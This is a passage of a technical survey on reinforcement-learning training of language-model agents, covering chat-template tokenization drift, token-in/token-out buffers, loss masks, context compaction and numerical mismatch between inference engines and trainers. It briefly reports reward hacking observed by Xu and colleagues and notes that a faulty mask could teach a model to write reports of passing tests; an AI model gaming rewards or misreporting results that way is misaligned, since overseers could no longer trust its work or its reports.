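where $\|$ means joining end to end. *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, a post by a contributor to the training framework verl, gives an example from Qwen2.5. Given a system message and a user message, the template renders just those two. Given the user message alone, it adds a default system message that introduces the model as Qwen. Rendering the two messages apart and joining the results would therefore produce a conversation with two system messages. The same template places two consecutive tool results inside one user turn, whereas rendering each result alone gives two turns.

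A later message can also change how the template renders an earlier one. Hugging Face found that Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call if the call is the last message, but omits the block once a tool result follows.

Developers render messages separately to find out which tokens belong to which message. One method in verl renders the first $i$ messages, then the first $i+1$, and treats everything past the length of the first string as the new message. This assumes that the second string begins with the first. If the template deletes 50 characters of old reasoning when the new message is added, the cut falls 50 characters too late and removes the start of the new message.

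### A tool call written back with different spacing

In an example from LMSYS, a model calls a command-line tool. The first line below is the model's output. The second is the same call as it appears in the next prompt, with ␣ marking each added space.

```
{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}
{"name":␣"bash",␣"arguments":␣{"cmd":␣"ls"}}
```

The engine parses the model's 40 characters into a structured object that stores the tool's name and arguments but not the spacing. For the next turn, the template converts the object back to text and by default puts a space after every colon and comma.

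The two lines agree for eight characters, up to the first colon. The ninth character is a quotation mark in the first line and a space in the second. The second line also has spaces at positions 17, 30 and 38, and is 44 characters long. The tokens may differ before the ninth character. If the vocabulary has a single token for a colon between two quotation marks, the encoder can use it in the first line starting at the seventh character, but the second line needs a different token there. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, token 330 is a space followed by a quotation mark. It occurs three times in Hugging Face's calculator call but does not occur in the first line above.

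Tokens before the call keep their probabilities, which depend only on earlier tokens. What happens next depends on which line the trainer uses.

- With the spaced line, probabilities change inside the call from the first altered token on. If the rollout succeeded, the gradient makes the model more likely to write spaces that it did not write.
- With the compact line, the call's own probabilities are right, but the engine sampled everything afterwards with the spaced line in its context. Every later position can draw on the tokens of the call, so every later probability can change.

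Most of those later changes are presumably tiny, but the change is probably larger at the next tool call, because models tend to repeat a format already in their context. The engine would assign a higher probability to a space after the colon than the trainer does.

vLLM's post points out that some parsers also repair invalid JSON automatically, which hides the model's mistakes from training. Suppose the model omits the final brace, the parser adds it and the task succeeds. A trainer that uses the repaired text reinforces a valid call that the model never produced. Keeping the sampled tokens would not solve this by itself, because training would then reinforce the malformed call. The harness has to reject the call, or the reward has to penalise it.

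verl's *Agent Loop* describes a parser that lifts a call out of the middle of a sentence and stores it separately. The remaining text closes up around the gap, and the message no longer records where the call stood. In the agent runs that *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) examines, control tokens sometimes leaked into the text of a response. A leaked control token is a single reserved ID when the model samples it, but the server re-encodes it as ordinary text on the next turn. In one case, a single wrong token led the parser to extract the name of a tool that did not exist.

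### Reasoning that disappears when a user message arrives

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before each answer. According to LMSYS, the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete all reasoning that comes before the last user message. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* gives an example. A user asks for 2 + 2, and the model reasons and answers. The user then asks why, and the model reasons, calls a search tool, reads the result, reasons again and answers. In the final rendering, Qwen3's template deletes only the reasoning behind the first answer. The template of QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, also deletes the reasoning that led to the search.

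In an ordinary chat, Qwen3's rule takes effect only when a person sends a message. But agent harnesses also send user messages during a task. Terminus-2, a harness for terminal agents, returns terminal output as user messages, and other harnesses send user messages to report that a tool call failed to parse. The rule deletes the reasoning before each of these messages, so a terminal agent can lose its earlier reasoning after every command.

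*Efficient Forward Pass for Agent RL* gives an example of how this affects a trainer that joins the turns into one sequence. A user asks for 15 + 27, then asks the model to multiply the result by 3, then asks for half of that. When the model answers the third question, its context contains the earlier answers, 42 and 126, but not the reasoning behind them. The joined training sequence includes that reasoning, so the trainer scores the third answer with a different context from the one the model had when generating it.

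Here the visible answers repeat everything that matters, so the probabilities may barely change. The effect should be larger when the reasoning contains something missing from the visible text. *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization* gives a hypothetical example in which a model's reasoning includes a plan to call three tools, but the model mistakenly calls only two. If the harness has deleted the plan, the engine may have given stopping after two calls quite a high probability. With the plan restored to the context, the trainer would probably give that stop a much lower probability.

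The trainer can't fix this by deleting the reasoning too, because the model sampled those tokens and the gradient must include them. Scoring each turn separately after its own shortened history is correct, but it repeats the computation that joining the turns was meant to save. By default, verl keeps the reasoning during both generation and training. This removes the mismatch but fills the context window faster, and both still differ from deployment wherever deployment uses the original template.

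### Missing and wrong tokens at the end of a turn

Qwen3 stops generating when it samples its end-of-turn marker, but its chat template adds a newline after that marker. A program that appends the next message to the saved tokens therefore omits the newline. If the harness re-renders the conversation for the engine, the engine's context includes the newline but the trainer's does not. If the engine continues from the saved tokens instead, both contexts lack the newline, so they match each other but not the template. verl's documentation warns that training on such turn boundaries causes no runtime failure.

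GLM-4.7 ends its turn by sampling the marker that opens the next one, either a user marker or a tool-result marker. After a tool call, it normally samples the tool-result marker. If the harness cannot parse the call and sends a user message instead, the saved sequence ends with the wrong marker. According to LMSYS, the training framework Miles replaces it with the right one and sets the loss mask to zero at that position. The mask is necessary because training on the new marker would reinforce or penalize the model for a token that the harness supplied. It also means that the model gets no gradient for ending its turn there.

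### When the loss mask covers the wrong tokens

A loss mask should select exactly the tokens that the model sampled. A program can record which tokens these are during generation, but a conversation rendered afterwards as one string doesn't show which tokens were sampled, so many tools reconstruct the mask. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option for training on assistant messages alone, which relies on special keywords in the chat template. TRL adds these keywords automatically for known model families. NVIDIA's *bridge.data.vlm_datasets.collate* documents a function that searches the sequence for the text of the assistant's messages.

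If the loss mask wrongly includes tool output, every output $o$ adds a term $A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid c)$ to the gradient, where $A$ is the advantage and $c$ is the context before $o$. With a constant advantage, this term would average to zero if the model had sampled $o$, but it doesn't because the tool produced $o$. The term trains the model on the tool's output as in supervised learning, making that output more likely when the rollout succeeds and less likely when it fails.

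Tool output is usually related to success, so advantages that average to zero don't cancel the term over many rollouts, as they would if the two were unrelated. For example, a coding agent's successful rollouts are more likely to contain reports of passing tests, so this error would make the model more likely to write such reports itself. The error can affect many tokens. In the calculator exchange, 18 of the 42 tokens after the question belong to the tool message.

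A loss mask can also leave out the end-of-turn marker. The template adds this marker, so a mask built by searching for the message's text will miss it unless the program adds it back. The model then gets no direct credit for stopping. In a successful rollout, each trained position raises the logit of some other token and, through the softmax, lowers the end marker's logit. In a failed rollout, each trained position lowers the other token's logit and raises the end marker's.

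In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example responses. *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, an issue report about TRL by the developer vwxyzjn, describes models fine-tuned this way that sometimes did not learn to stop. The main cause was that the data preparation might not append the end-of-sequence token to the examples, so the models had no example of stopping to learn from. The report gives no failure rate. In reinforcement learning, the model samples the end-of-sequence token itself, so the same failure would require a faulty mask or a re-rendering that dropped the token.

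The opposite mistake can occur when a rollout reaches its length limit. The model never sampled an end marker, but a template that re-renders the conversation will add one. If the mask includes it among the model's tokens, the trainer applies the advantage to it as if the model had sampled it. Truncated answers usually score badly, so the gradient would probably discourage stopping and make truncation more common.

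### Summaries in place of history

Long-running coding agents often replace dozens of turns with a short summary when they approach the context limit. Some also delegate work to a second agent and receive only a summary of what it did. Hugging Face argues that the training objective is undefined after such an edit, because the new prompt was never sampled as a trajectory.

That claim seems too strong, because the engine received the new prompt and sampled a response to it, so $\pi_\theta(a_i\mid p_i)$ is well defined. He et al. treat the harness as part of the agent's environment, which makes a summary another observation. However, the turns before and after an edit cannot be joined into a single sequence.

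Hugging Face's workaround is to treat everything up to the last edit as prompt and train only on what follows. It estimates that this can leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. Starting a new training sample at each edit keeps all the sampled tokens but splits one rollout into several samples.

Summaries can also cause problems without any mismatch. In one of Yang and colleagues' training campaigns, the requested summary length did not fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The fallback for failed attempts kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more rollouts ran out of time. Scoring every token after the exact prompt used to generate it would not have helped, because the prompts lacked the information the agents needed.

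### How often continuity breaks

Yang and colleagues joined the turns of their terminal agent, T1, into long sequences and audited 1,402 training samples. The audit located each sampled response inside the next prompt and compared the two. It found that 0.0000% of the tokens that carried loss had drifted. This is better evidence that the code works than that the harness preserves tokens, because the assembly rule inserts the sampled tokens whatever the next prompt contains.

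Yang and colleagues report that 2.6% of tokens in the audited run were conditioned on different contexts in training and generation, because the trainer used the sampled IDs in the history while the engine had received re-encoded ones. That is more than thirty times the highest rate in Dong and Qin's audit, although it may include every token of a re-encoded message, not only those whose IDs changed. The rule for these cases also requires the decoded text to match, so the figure excludes rewritten tool calls and deleted reasoning. T1 does not estimate how the difference affected training, since Yang and colleagues did not run a version that varied it alone.

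He et al. counted breaks of every kind. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 6,000 software-repair tasks and started a new training sample at every break. They report that 36% of rollouts had no breaks and that the average was 2.41 training samples per rollout. They then compared three ways of accounting for the extra samples.

| Baseline for the advantage | How the loss is averaged | Validation reward |
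|---|---|---|
| Over samples | Over all tokens | 35.0% |
| Over rollouts | Over all tokens | 33.1% |
| Over rollouts | Within each rollout, then over rollouts | 38.2% |

He et al. favour the third version, in which policy entropy (the randomness of the model's choices) also grew more slowly than in the second. But we can learn little about broken continuity from the third version's advantage over the second, because the two differ in how much long rollouts count, and neither averages the loss in a way that depends on how many samples a rollout becomes. Only the first two rows isolate a correction for the number of samples, and the reward was slightly lower with the correction.

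The differences are also small for a test of 400 held-out tasks. If each score comes from one pass over the tasks, its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. All three versions trained on broken-up rollouts, so the comparison can't show how much the breaks themselves lowered the scores.

The third version raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, from 41.8% to 56.4%, even though almost two-thirds of its rollouts had split into several samples. Frequent splitting therefore does not have to prevent learning, as long as the trainer scores each response as a continuation of the prompt that the engine received.

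## Carrying the sampled token IDs through to training

The turns of a rollout can be joined only if each new prompt begins with exactly the tokens that came before it. Developers usually ensure this with *token-in, token-out*, the rule that software keeps the sampled token IDs and passes them on unchanged instead of re-encoding the text. The rule is easy to follow in a program that controls the whole rollout, but harder when the agent harness exchanges only messages. If the harness rewrites the history, the turns before and after that point cannot be joined even under this rule.

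### One buffer that only grows

Hugging Face describes the rule as a loop around a single list of token IDs called the *buffer*. The program keeps the loss mask and the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens alongside the buffer.

1. The program renders and encodes the opening messages and puts their IDs in the buffer, with a mask of 0.
2. It sends the buffer to the inference engine as the prompt. It then appends the IDs that the engine samples, with their log-probabilities and a mask of 1.
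3. It decodes a copy of the new IDs to look for a tool call. If there is none, the rollout ends.
4. It runs the tool, encodes only the tool's message, appends those IDs with a mask of 0 and returns to step 2.

In the calculator exchange, the mask after the question has 21 ones for the call, 18 zeros for the tool message and three ones for the answer. Each token's source is known when the program appends it, so the program never has to search a finished conversation for role markers. The parsed call is used only to run the tool, so a parser that changes the call's spacing can no longer change the model's context.

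Saving the sampled IDs for the trainer does not prevent a mismatch if the engine still reads re-encoded text. Some frameworks put the saved IDs back into the next prompt wherever its text matches the stored history. He and colleagues object that this changes the context in which the trainer scores the next response. If the engine read "HAV" and "ING" but the training sequence contains "H" and "AVING", the trainer scores the next response after tokens that the engine never received. The objection holds only if the replacement happens after the engine has read its prompt, because making the replacement first and sending the engine the result gives the engine and the trainer the same context.

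The objection does seem to apply to the system described in *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A proxy forwards messages from an unmodified harness to the engine and records the token IDs on both sides. To join two calls, the software first compares their messages loosely and checks that the second prompt begins with the first prompt. It then writes the sampled response into the training sequence in place of the engine's re-rendered copy. Xu and colleagues guarantee that the model sampled every token that carries loss. But the software doesn't check that the response and its copy have the same tokens, so they don't guarantee that later responses have the same context in training as they had when they were sampled.

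### Encoding only the tool's message

Step 4 still needs the chat template, because each model uses its own markers around a tool result. Rendering the result alone can give the wrong text, since a template's output for one message may depend on the others. The program therefore renders a short dummy conversation twice, once without the tool message and once with it, and keeps only the text that the second version adds.

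Let $T(M)$ be the token IDs for a list of messages $M$, let $D$ be a dummy conversation that ends in a tool call, and let $m$ be the new tool message. The program needs the tokens $\Delta$ that satisfy

$$T(D\,\|\,m)=T(D)\,\|\,\Delta.$$

$\Delta$ exists only if $T(D\,\|\,m)$ begins with exactly $T(D)$, a condition Hugging Face calls *prefix preservation*. In its example for Qwen2.5, $D$ is the question "What's 2+2?" followed by a calculator call, and $m$ is the result "4". $\Delta$ is the 18-token tool message, made up of 17 formatting tokens and the "4". The program can reuse the same dummy conversation $D$ throughout a rollout, as long as the template formats a tool result the same way regardless of earlier turns.

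Hugging Face tested the condition on 19 model families, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and GLM-5, by rendering a dummy tool call with and without a dummy result. Eighteen passed with their templates unchanged.

The exception was Qwen3, because its template drops an empty reasoning block once a tool result follows the call. A program that cuts the longer rendering at the length of $T(D)$ then cuts too late and loses the start of the tool message, including the marker that opens the turn. One line in the template includes the block only if the turn comes last or contains some reasoning. Hugging Face replaces this condition with `true`, so the block appears in both renderings and the subtraction gives the right tokens.

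The test covers only a single call followed by a single result, so a template that passes can still cause problems in other situations. Qwen2.5's template passes, but it groups consecutive tool results, so a program has to render all the results of a turn together. If a harness returns terminal output as user messages, the template must also preserve the prefix when a user message is added. Templates that delete earlier reasoning at that point can fail to do this.

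### Hand-written renderers

Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) argues for more model-specific code. The company, which develops open-source training software, had run into two problems when using a generic buffer with dummy conversations.

The first was the dummy itself, which began with an assistant message. Templates like Qwen3.5's raise an error if a conversation contains no user message. In other cases the dummy produced plausible text that did not extend the earlier tokens correctly, without raising an error. Hugging Face's dummy begins with a user message and Qwen3.5 passes its test, so that error, at least, came from the choice of dummy and not from the method.

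The other problem was that responses truncated at their token limit had no end-of-turn marker. The generic code could not supply the one the model's format required, so it went back to sending messages, which reintroduced all the drift the buffer was meant to prevent.

A *renderer* is a Python object that a developer writes for one model family. Given the previous prompt, the sampled response and the new messages, it returns a prompt that begins with the earlier tokens unchanged, or returns nothing if it cannot confirm that the extension is safe. After a truncated response, it adds the family's end-of-turn marker with a mask of 0. It does not accept new assistant messages, since rendering them would replace sampled tokens with the template's version. It looks for tool calls in the token IDs rather than the decoded text, so ordinary text that spells out a tool-call marker does not count as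 a call.

Hugging Face objects that every new model family needs a new renderer and every template change adds maintenance. It also argues that most of these safeguards protect against re-encoding, which a buffer already rules out. On truncation, it replies that a rollout ends when it reaches the length limit, so the turn doesn't need to be closed. That works if the limit applies to the whole rollout. But if it applies to each response and the harness continues afterwards, the next prompt lacks the end-of-turn marker, and Prime Intellect's concern is justified. Hugging Face does recommend a renderer when the engine's interface accepts only messages.

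### A server that keeps the buffer for the agent

Many harnesses cannot handle token IDs. They send the full history as messages on every call and receive a message back. The training framework Miles places a *session server* between such a harness and the engine. According to *Miles v0.1*, the server stores the prompt IDs, the sampled IDs and their log-probabilities after each response. When the next request arrives, the server finds the stored history that the request continues and encodes only the new messages. Uni-Agent's *Gateway and Trajectories* describes a similar server for verl.

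Miles requires the conversation to be append-only at three levels, which LMSYS sets out:

- **Messages.** The harness may add messages to the list but may not change earlier ones.
- **Rendered text.** Miles supplies modified templates that keep old reasoning. Users declare whether the harness will add tool, user or system messages, and Miles selects a template configuration that leaves earlier text unchanged for those roles.
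- **Tokens.** The server encodes new messages and never re-encodes old ones.

The server needs a small patch for each model to join old and new tokens correctly. The patch for Qwen3 adds a missing newline, and the one for GLM-4.7 corrects the turn marker. Hugging Face's complaint about maintenance therefore applies to the server too, although a patch is much shorter than a renderer.

Harnesses do not always send the model's messages back unchanged. Prime Intellect found that a repair function in the coding agent opencode could rewrite the tool name "Bash" as "bash". Miles checks whether a returned message still matches the stored one. Its strictest setting compares the role, text, reasoning and tool calls. A looser setting also accepts arguments with the same JSON content in a different layout. The loosest compares only the role and the visible text, which is often empty when the model calls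 a tool. Under this setting, if the harness replaced one such call with another, the server would treat the two turns as identical and keep the stored one. The training history would then contain a call that the agent never made, and no error would appear.

After each rollout, a comparator renders the full message list from scratch and checks the buffer against the result. It splits both sequences at the markers between messages, checks that the markers match, and compares the decoded text between them. Comparing decoded text avoids reporting harmless differences in how the same text is tokenized. Fixed rules produce the markers and the text of tool, user and system messages, so any difference there indicates a bug.

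Differences in the assistant's text only go into a log. The model may leave a reasoning block unclosed or put unusual spaces around a tool call, and the template then writes the same message in its standard form. In these cases the buffer is the accurate record, not the fresh rendering. The drawback is that a parser bug that damaged assistant messages would presumably also appear only in the log.

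LMSYS says a difference between the two sequences shows that the trainer is using a context the model never received. That seems slightly wrong for Miles, because its engine receives the buffer itself. In Miles, a difference means that the buffer has departed from the template's format. This can still matter, because the deployed model may receive conversations in that format.

Miles's maintainers also run two checks before they support a model family, one on rendered token sequences and one with a live model. The live check is necessary because a template that is append-only by itself can still fail once a parser processes real output. The server does not yet handle images or video.

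### One training sample per turn or per task

Training on each call separately is correct but expensive. Suppose a rollout has $n$ turns that each add $L$ tokens. A single joined sequence contains $nL$ tokens. Separate samples contain

$$L(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}L$$

tokens, which is $(n+1)/2$ times as many. Prime Intellect's example of five turns gives a factor of 3, and 50 turns would give about 25.

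Xu and colleagues trained coding agents with and without joining calls, using the same model and hardware. Over three training steps, joining calls where possible reduced the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes. The GPUs that generate rollouts were busy 88% of the time instead of 20%, because they spent less time waiting for the trainer.

When the prefixes match exactly, joining the turns leaves each token's context and advantage unchanged, so its term in the gradient is also unchanged apart from rounding. Training on joined turns and training on separate calls can then differ only in how they weight these terms. With separate calls, an average over samples would count a rollout with 100 calls 100 times. This difference in weighting may explain why Xu and colleagues saw significant reward hacking (the model earning reward without doing the task as intended)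 when they trained on separate calls and gave each one the reward of the whole rollout. They blame poor credit assignment and the lack of normalization over the rollout, but give no measurements.

When the prefixes do not match, both Prime Intellect's trainer and that of He and colleagues start a new sample at the break and resume joining calls from there. If a five-turn rollout breaks at the fourth turn, the trainer receives two samples instead of five. Any remaining drift then adds computation but does not corrupt the context. He and colleagues add that all samples from one rollout should go into the same optimizer update, so that the trainer evaluates every part of the rollout under the same weights.

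Tree-structured training can avoid the repeated computation even after a break. The trainer processes a shared prefix once, and a special attention mask lets each token see only the earlier tokens on its own branch. He and colleagues decided against it because it needs custom attention code and makes work harder to distribute across GPUs.

### Training across a rewritten history

Token-in, token-out cannot repair breaks that the harness makes on purpose, such as deleting old reasoning or replacing earlier turns with a summary (*compaction*). To make fewer breaks, Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension* suggests keeping all reasoning for several turns and then deleting it at once. Deleting every ten turns turns a 50-turn rollout into five samples, instead of the 50 produced by deleting at every turn. The context grows between deletions but stays bounded.

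Hugging Face's workaround of freezing everything up to the last rewrite as prompt leaves only a short remainder to train on. It also freezes the summaries, so the model gets no gradient for writing good ones. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) show that this loss matters. They kept the model that carried out the coding tasks fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

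They therefore train on every segment between rewrites and on every summary, each as a separate sequence after the prompt that produced it. All segments share the final reward. This creates a problem for PPO, which can use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate an advantage for each token, and gives less weight to a reward that lies further ahead. If the software handles each segment separately, it places the final reward at the end of every segment, so early work appears closer to the outcome than it was. To compensate, Li, Hou and colleagues multiply the advantages in segment $s$ by

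$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}},$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of trainable tokens in later segments and $\gamma\lambda$ is the discount per token. With a discount of 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, the factor is 0.37. The correction is approximate, because an exact calculation would have to pass estimates from later segments back to earlier ones and could not process the segments in parallel.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, divide rollouts into segments the same way and train with GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Their agent chooses when to compact, so the reward also trains that choice. Both groups average the loss over tokens, so a rollout doesn't gain weight just because it has more segments.

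Reinforcement learning raised AutoCompact's score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.2% to 39.6%, and CompactionRL raised GLM-4.5-Air's score to 66.4%, 6.6 points above the untrained model using compaction. These results show that a model can learn from rollouts with rewritten histories. However, the gains include the ordinary benefits of reinforcement learning, so neither comparison isolates the benefit of training on the earlier segments instead of freezing them.

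## Why two engines give the same tokens different probabilities

Passing the sampled token IDs through unchanged gives the trainer the right tokens, and the right context if the engine read those same IDs. The trainer's probabilities can still differ from the engine's, even when both use the same weights. Computing a probability takes billions of additions and multiplications, and computers round the results. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders round at different points, so they can get different sums.

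### How the order of addition changes a sum

Most language models now train in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 in BF16. If it adds from left to right, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, and adding the second 0.003 still gives 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078.

GPU programs reduce this error by keeping running sums in FP32, a 32-bit format whose numbers near 1 are 65,536 times closer together than in BF16. But they usually round the finished sum to BF16 before the next operation. If two orders of addition give 1.0039061 and 1.0039064 in FP32, the first rounds to 1 in BF16 and the second to 1.0078. Rounding has increased the difference from 0.0000003 to 0.0078, and every later layer starts from slightly different inputs.

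### Why a small average can hide a large gap

These errors affect tokens unevenly, as the Qwen3-8B sentence from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* shows. The engine, running in BF16 on a competition mathematics problem, chose "that", but the trainer gave a colon and line break a probability of 56%. Because the engine always took its most likely token, it can have given the colon and line break at most 50%. The two programs therefore differed by at least six percentage points at that position.

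Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) derives a formula that helps to explain the unevenness. If rounding changes the logit of each token $v$ by a small amount $\delta z_v$, the log-probability of the sampled token $a$ changes by about

$$\delta\log\pi(a)\approx\delta z_a-\sum_v\pi(v)\,\delta z_v.$$

Suppose rounding raises the sampled token's logit by 0.1 and leaves the others alone. The token's log-probability then rises by about $0.1\,(1-\pi(a))$. This is 0.0001 for a token with probability 0.999 and 0.098 for a token with probability 0.02, almost a thousand times as much. Many tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain given the text before them. In the Qwen3-8B sentence, "there", "real" and "numbers" all had log-probabilities of zero to three decimal places. Tokens like these keep the average gap low even when the gaps at uncertain positions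 are large.

The average gap in log-probability can be small even when a few tokens have large gaps. If 999 tokens have a gap of 0.001 and one has a gap of 1.0, the average is 0.002. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* recorded small average gaps in each batch while training Qwen3-1.7B, although some tokens had gaps close to 1.0. A gap of 1.0 means that one engine's probability is about 2.7 times the other's, far outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

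### Batch size and the choice of kernel

An inference engine processes requests in batches whose size changes as requests arrive and finish. For each operation, it runs a *kernel*, a small GPU program, and the fastest kernel depends on the batch. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* explains that kernels for large batches mostly divide the work by request, while kernels for small batches split each request among many processors to keep them busy. Each processor then computes part of a sum, and the kernel adds the parts. The order in which the engine adds a request's numbers therefore depends on how many other requests share its batch.

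*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces several of these choices. The standard attention kernel uses the batch to decide how many parts to split a sum into, and the kernel for mixture-of-experts layers takes its settings from a table indexed by the number of tokens in the batch. Even with a single request, the engine and the trainer group the numbers differently, because the engine reads a prompt of, say, 100 tokens and then generates 50 more one at a time, while the trainer processes all 150 at once.

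A Thinking Machines post quoted by Willison (2025) attributes differences in token probabilities to changing batch sizes, rather than to the more common explanation, the unpredictable order in which GPU processors finish. That order can matter for *atomic additions*, in which processors add to a shared total as they finish, but the post reports that there is usually "not a single atomic add present" when a model computes its outputs. The measurements in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) support this. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the hardware, software, number format and division of the model across GPUs stayed fixed. When the engine processed whole prompts, batch size stopped affecting the results for prompts above 4,000 tokens, presumably because prompts that long were already enough work for the engine to use the same kernel at any batch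 size.

Xin and colleagues measured how often the load on an engine changes what a model writes. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at three levels of load, using the SGLang engine with its standard settings and no random sampling. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

*Batch-invariant* kernels remove the effect by adding each request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the rest of the batch. Thinking Machines published a set of them, and vLLM and SGLang now have modes that use the same approach. These modes exclude many of the fastest kernels. In Xin and colleagues' tests, SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as the standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns occurred partly because requests arrived faster than the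 slower mode could process them.

Detent recovers most of this speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that only the choice among them varies with the batch. Detent analyses the code that makes this choice and replaces a few batch-dependent values (nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B) with constants. It then tunes the constants to the expected traffic, which took 10 to 20 minutes. The median time per output token was on average 8–11% higher than with the standard settings. But constants tuned for one kind of traffic can be slow for another, by a factor of more than four in the worst case.

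*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open models, describes a different solution. The developers wanted bit-for-bit identical results across pretraining, later training and inference, so they could not let the attention kernel split a sequence across processors, as it usually would. But giving each sequence to one processor leaves part of the GPU idle when the last few sequences do not fill it. They therefore wrote two kernels, one that uses a single processor per sequence and another that spreads the last few sequences over several processors but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. They also replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library with their own and mostly stopped splitting individual sums. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the remaining overhead for attention during generation as negligible.

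### Splitting a model across GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels do not help when the engine and the trainer divide the model differently. Under *tensor parallelism*, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, show that only some of these slices cause trouble. If each GPU computes different outputs, nothing needs adding across GPUs. But in the last step of each attention and feed-forward block, each of $C$ GPUs computes a part of every output, and the GPUs add their parts:

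$$XW=\sum_{i=1}^{C}X_iW_i,$$

where $X$ is the input, $W$ is the weight matrix, and $X_i$ and $W_i$ are the slices on GPU $i$.

To sum four blocks, one GPU adds them in sequence, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. Two GPUs compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ separately and then add the results, so the total can round differently. This mismatch often occurs in reinforcement learning because generation engines split matrix multiplications across GPUs for speed, whereas FSDP trainers usually do not.

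Zhang and colleagues fix the order of addition with a binary tree, so that every configuration computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. One GPU adds all the blocks in that order, two GPUs each compute one bracket, and four GPUs each take one block and combine them in the same pairs. Their kernels use the same tree within each GPU and between GPUs.

Without the tree, changing the number of GPUs among 1, 2, 4 and 8 made Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, vary by over 4%. The contest has only 30 problems, so this variation shows that the outputs are sensitive to the number of GPUs but doesn't establish which number is better. In a summary of the same work, Zhang and colleagues report that the tree reduced the measured divergence between engine and trainer to zero during reinforcement learning, and that rewards rose higher than with batch-invariant kernels alone. They also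 note that different generations of GPU use different instructions for the same calculation, so getting identical bits also requires matching hardware.

### Running the same arithmetic in both programs

A perfectly repeatable engine can still compute different probabilities from a trainer that uses different kernels. In one comparison, Xin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K for 100 steps. An ordinary trainer matched the engine's log-probabilities bit for bit on 1.0–47.7% of tokens. Combining SGLang's batch-invariant mode with a trainer that used separate batch-invariant operations raised the range only to 9.9–63.9%. A trainer that ran Detent's own kernels with the same constants matched on every token.

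The vLLM and TorchTitan teams had already shown that two established programs can compute exactly the same probabilities. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, using vLLM to generate and TorchTitan to train, and checked every kernel call in the forward pass (the calculation from input tokens to probabilities). Where vLLM combined several operations into one, they imported the combined operation into TorchTitan. Inference kernels cannot compute gradients, so the teams also had to write a backward pass for each imported operation.

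With matching kernels, the divergence between the engine and the trainer was exactly zero throughout. During 100 training steps, the model reached a higher reward in fewer steps than it did when the engine used different kernels, but the matched run was 2.4 times slower. The two programs still contained separate copies of the model's code, so according to vLLM, any small change to one copy could bring the mismatch back. The engine and trainer also took turns on a single machine, which is uncommon in large runs.

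Detent's matched training on Llama-3.1-8B had a much smaller slowdown. Generation took 1.03 times as long per token as in the standard setup, and a whole training step took at most 4% longer. On another model, the whole process took 1.18 times as long per token. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2.4-fold slowdown because the models, hardware and baselines differ. Still, they suggest that much of the earlier slowdown came from the implementation rather than from requiring exact agreement.

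### FP16 in place of BF16

Two programs that use different kernels can also produce closer results if each rounds less. BF16 divides its 16 bits into a sign bit, 8 bits for a number's scale and 7 for its digits. The older format FP16 uses 5 bits for scale and 10 for digits, so its numbers are eight times closer together, and the next number after 1 is 1.00098. But its range is much smaller. The largest FP16 number is about 65,500, compared with $3.4\times10^{38}$ in BF16, and small gradients can round to zero. *Loss scaling* compensates by multiplying the loss by a large factor before the trainer computes gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

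Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, proposed using FP16 in both programs. They sampled 32 answers to each question in two mathematics benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then scored the answers with a trainer holding the same weights. The mismatch over a whole answer grew with the answer's length in BF16, and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. The advantage of FP16 is the closer agreement between the programs, since the model was about equally accurate in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

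Qi and colleagues tested training on 1,460 problems that the model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually learn to solve nearly all of them. With BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before collapsing. The only stable BF16 correction, which discards responses with a large mismatch, reached 95%, while FP16 reached 99%. On AIME 2024, the best score was 39% with FP16 and 34% with that correction. FP16 was also more stable in runs with a mixture-of-experts model, a 14-billion-parameter model and a Llama-based model.

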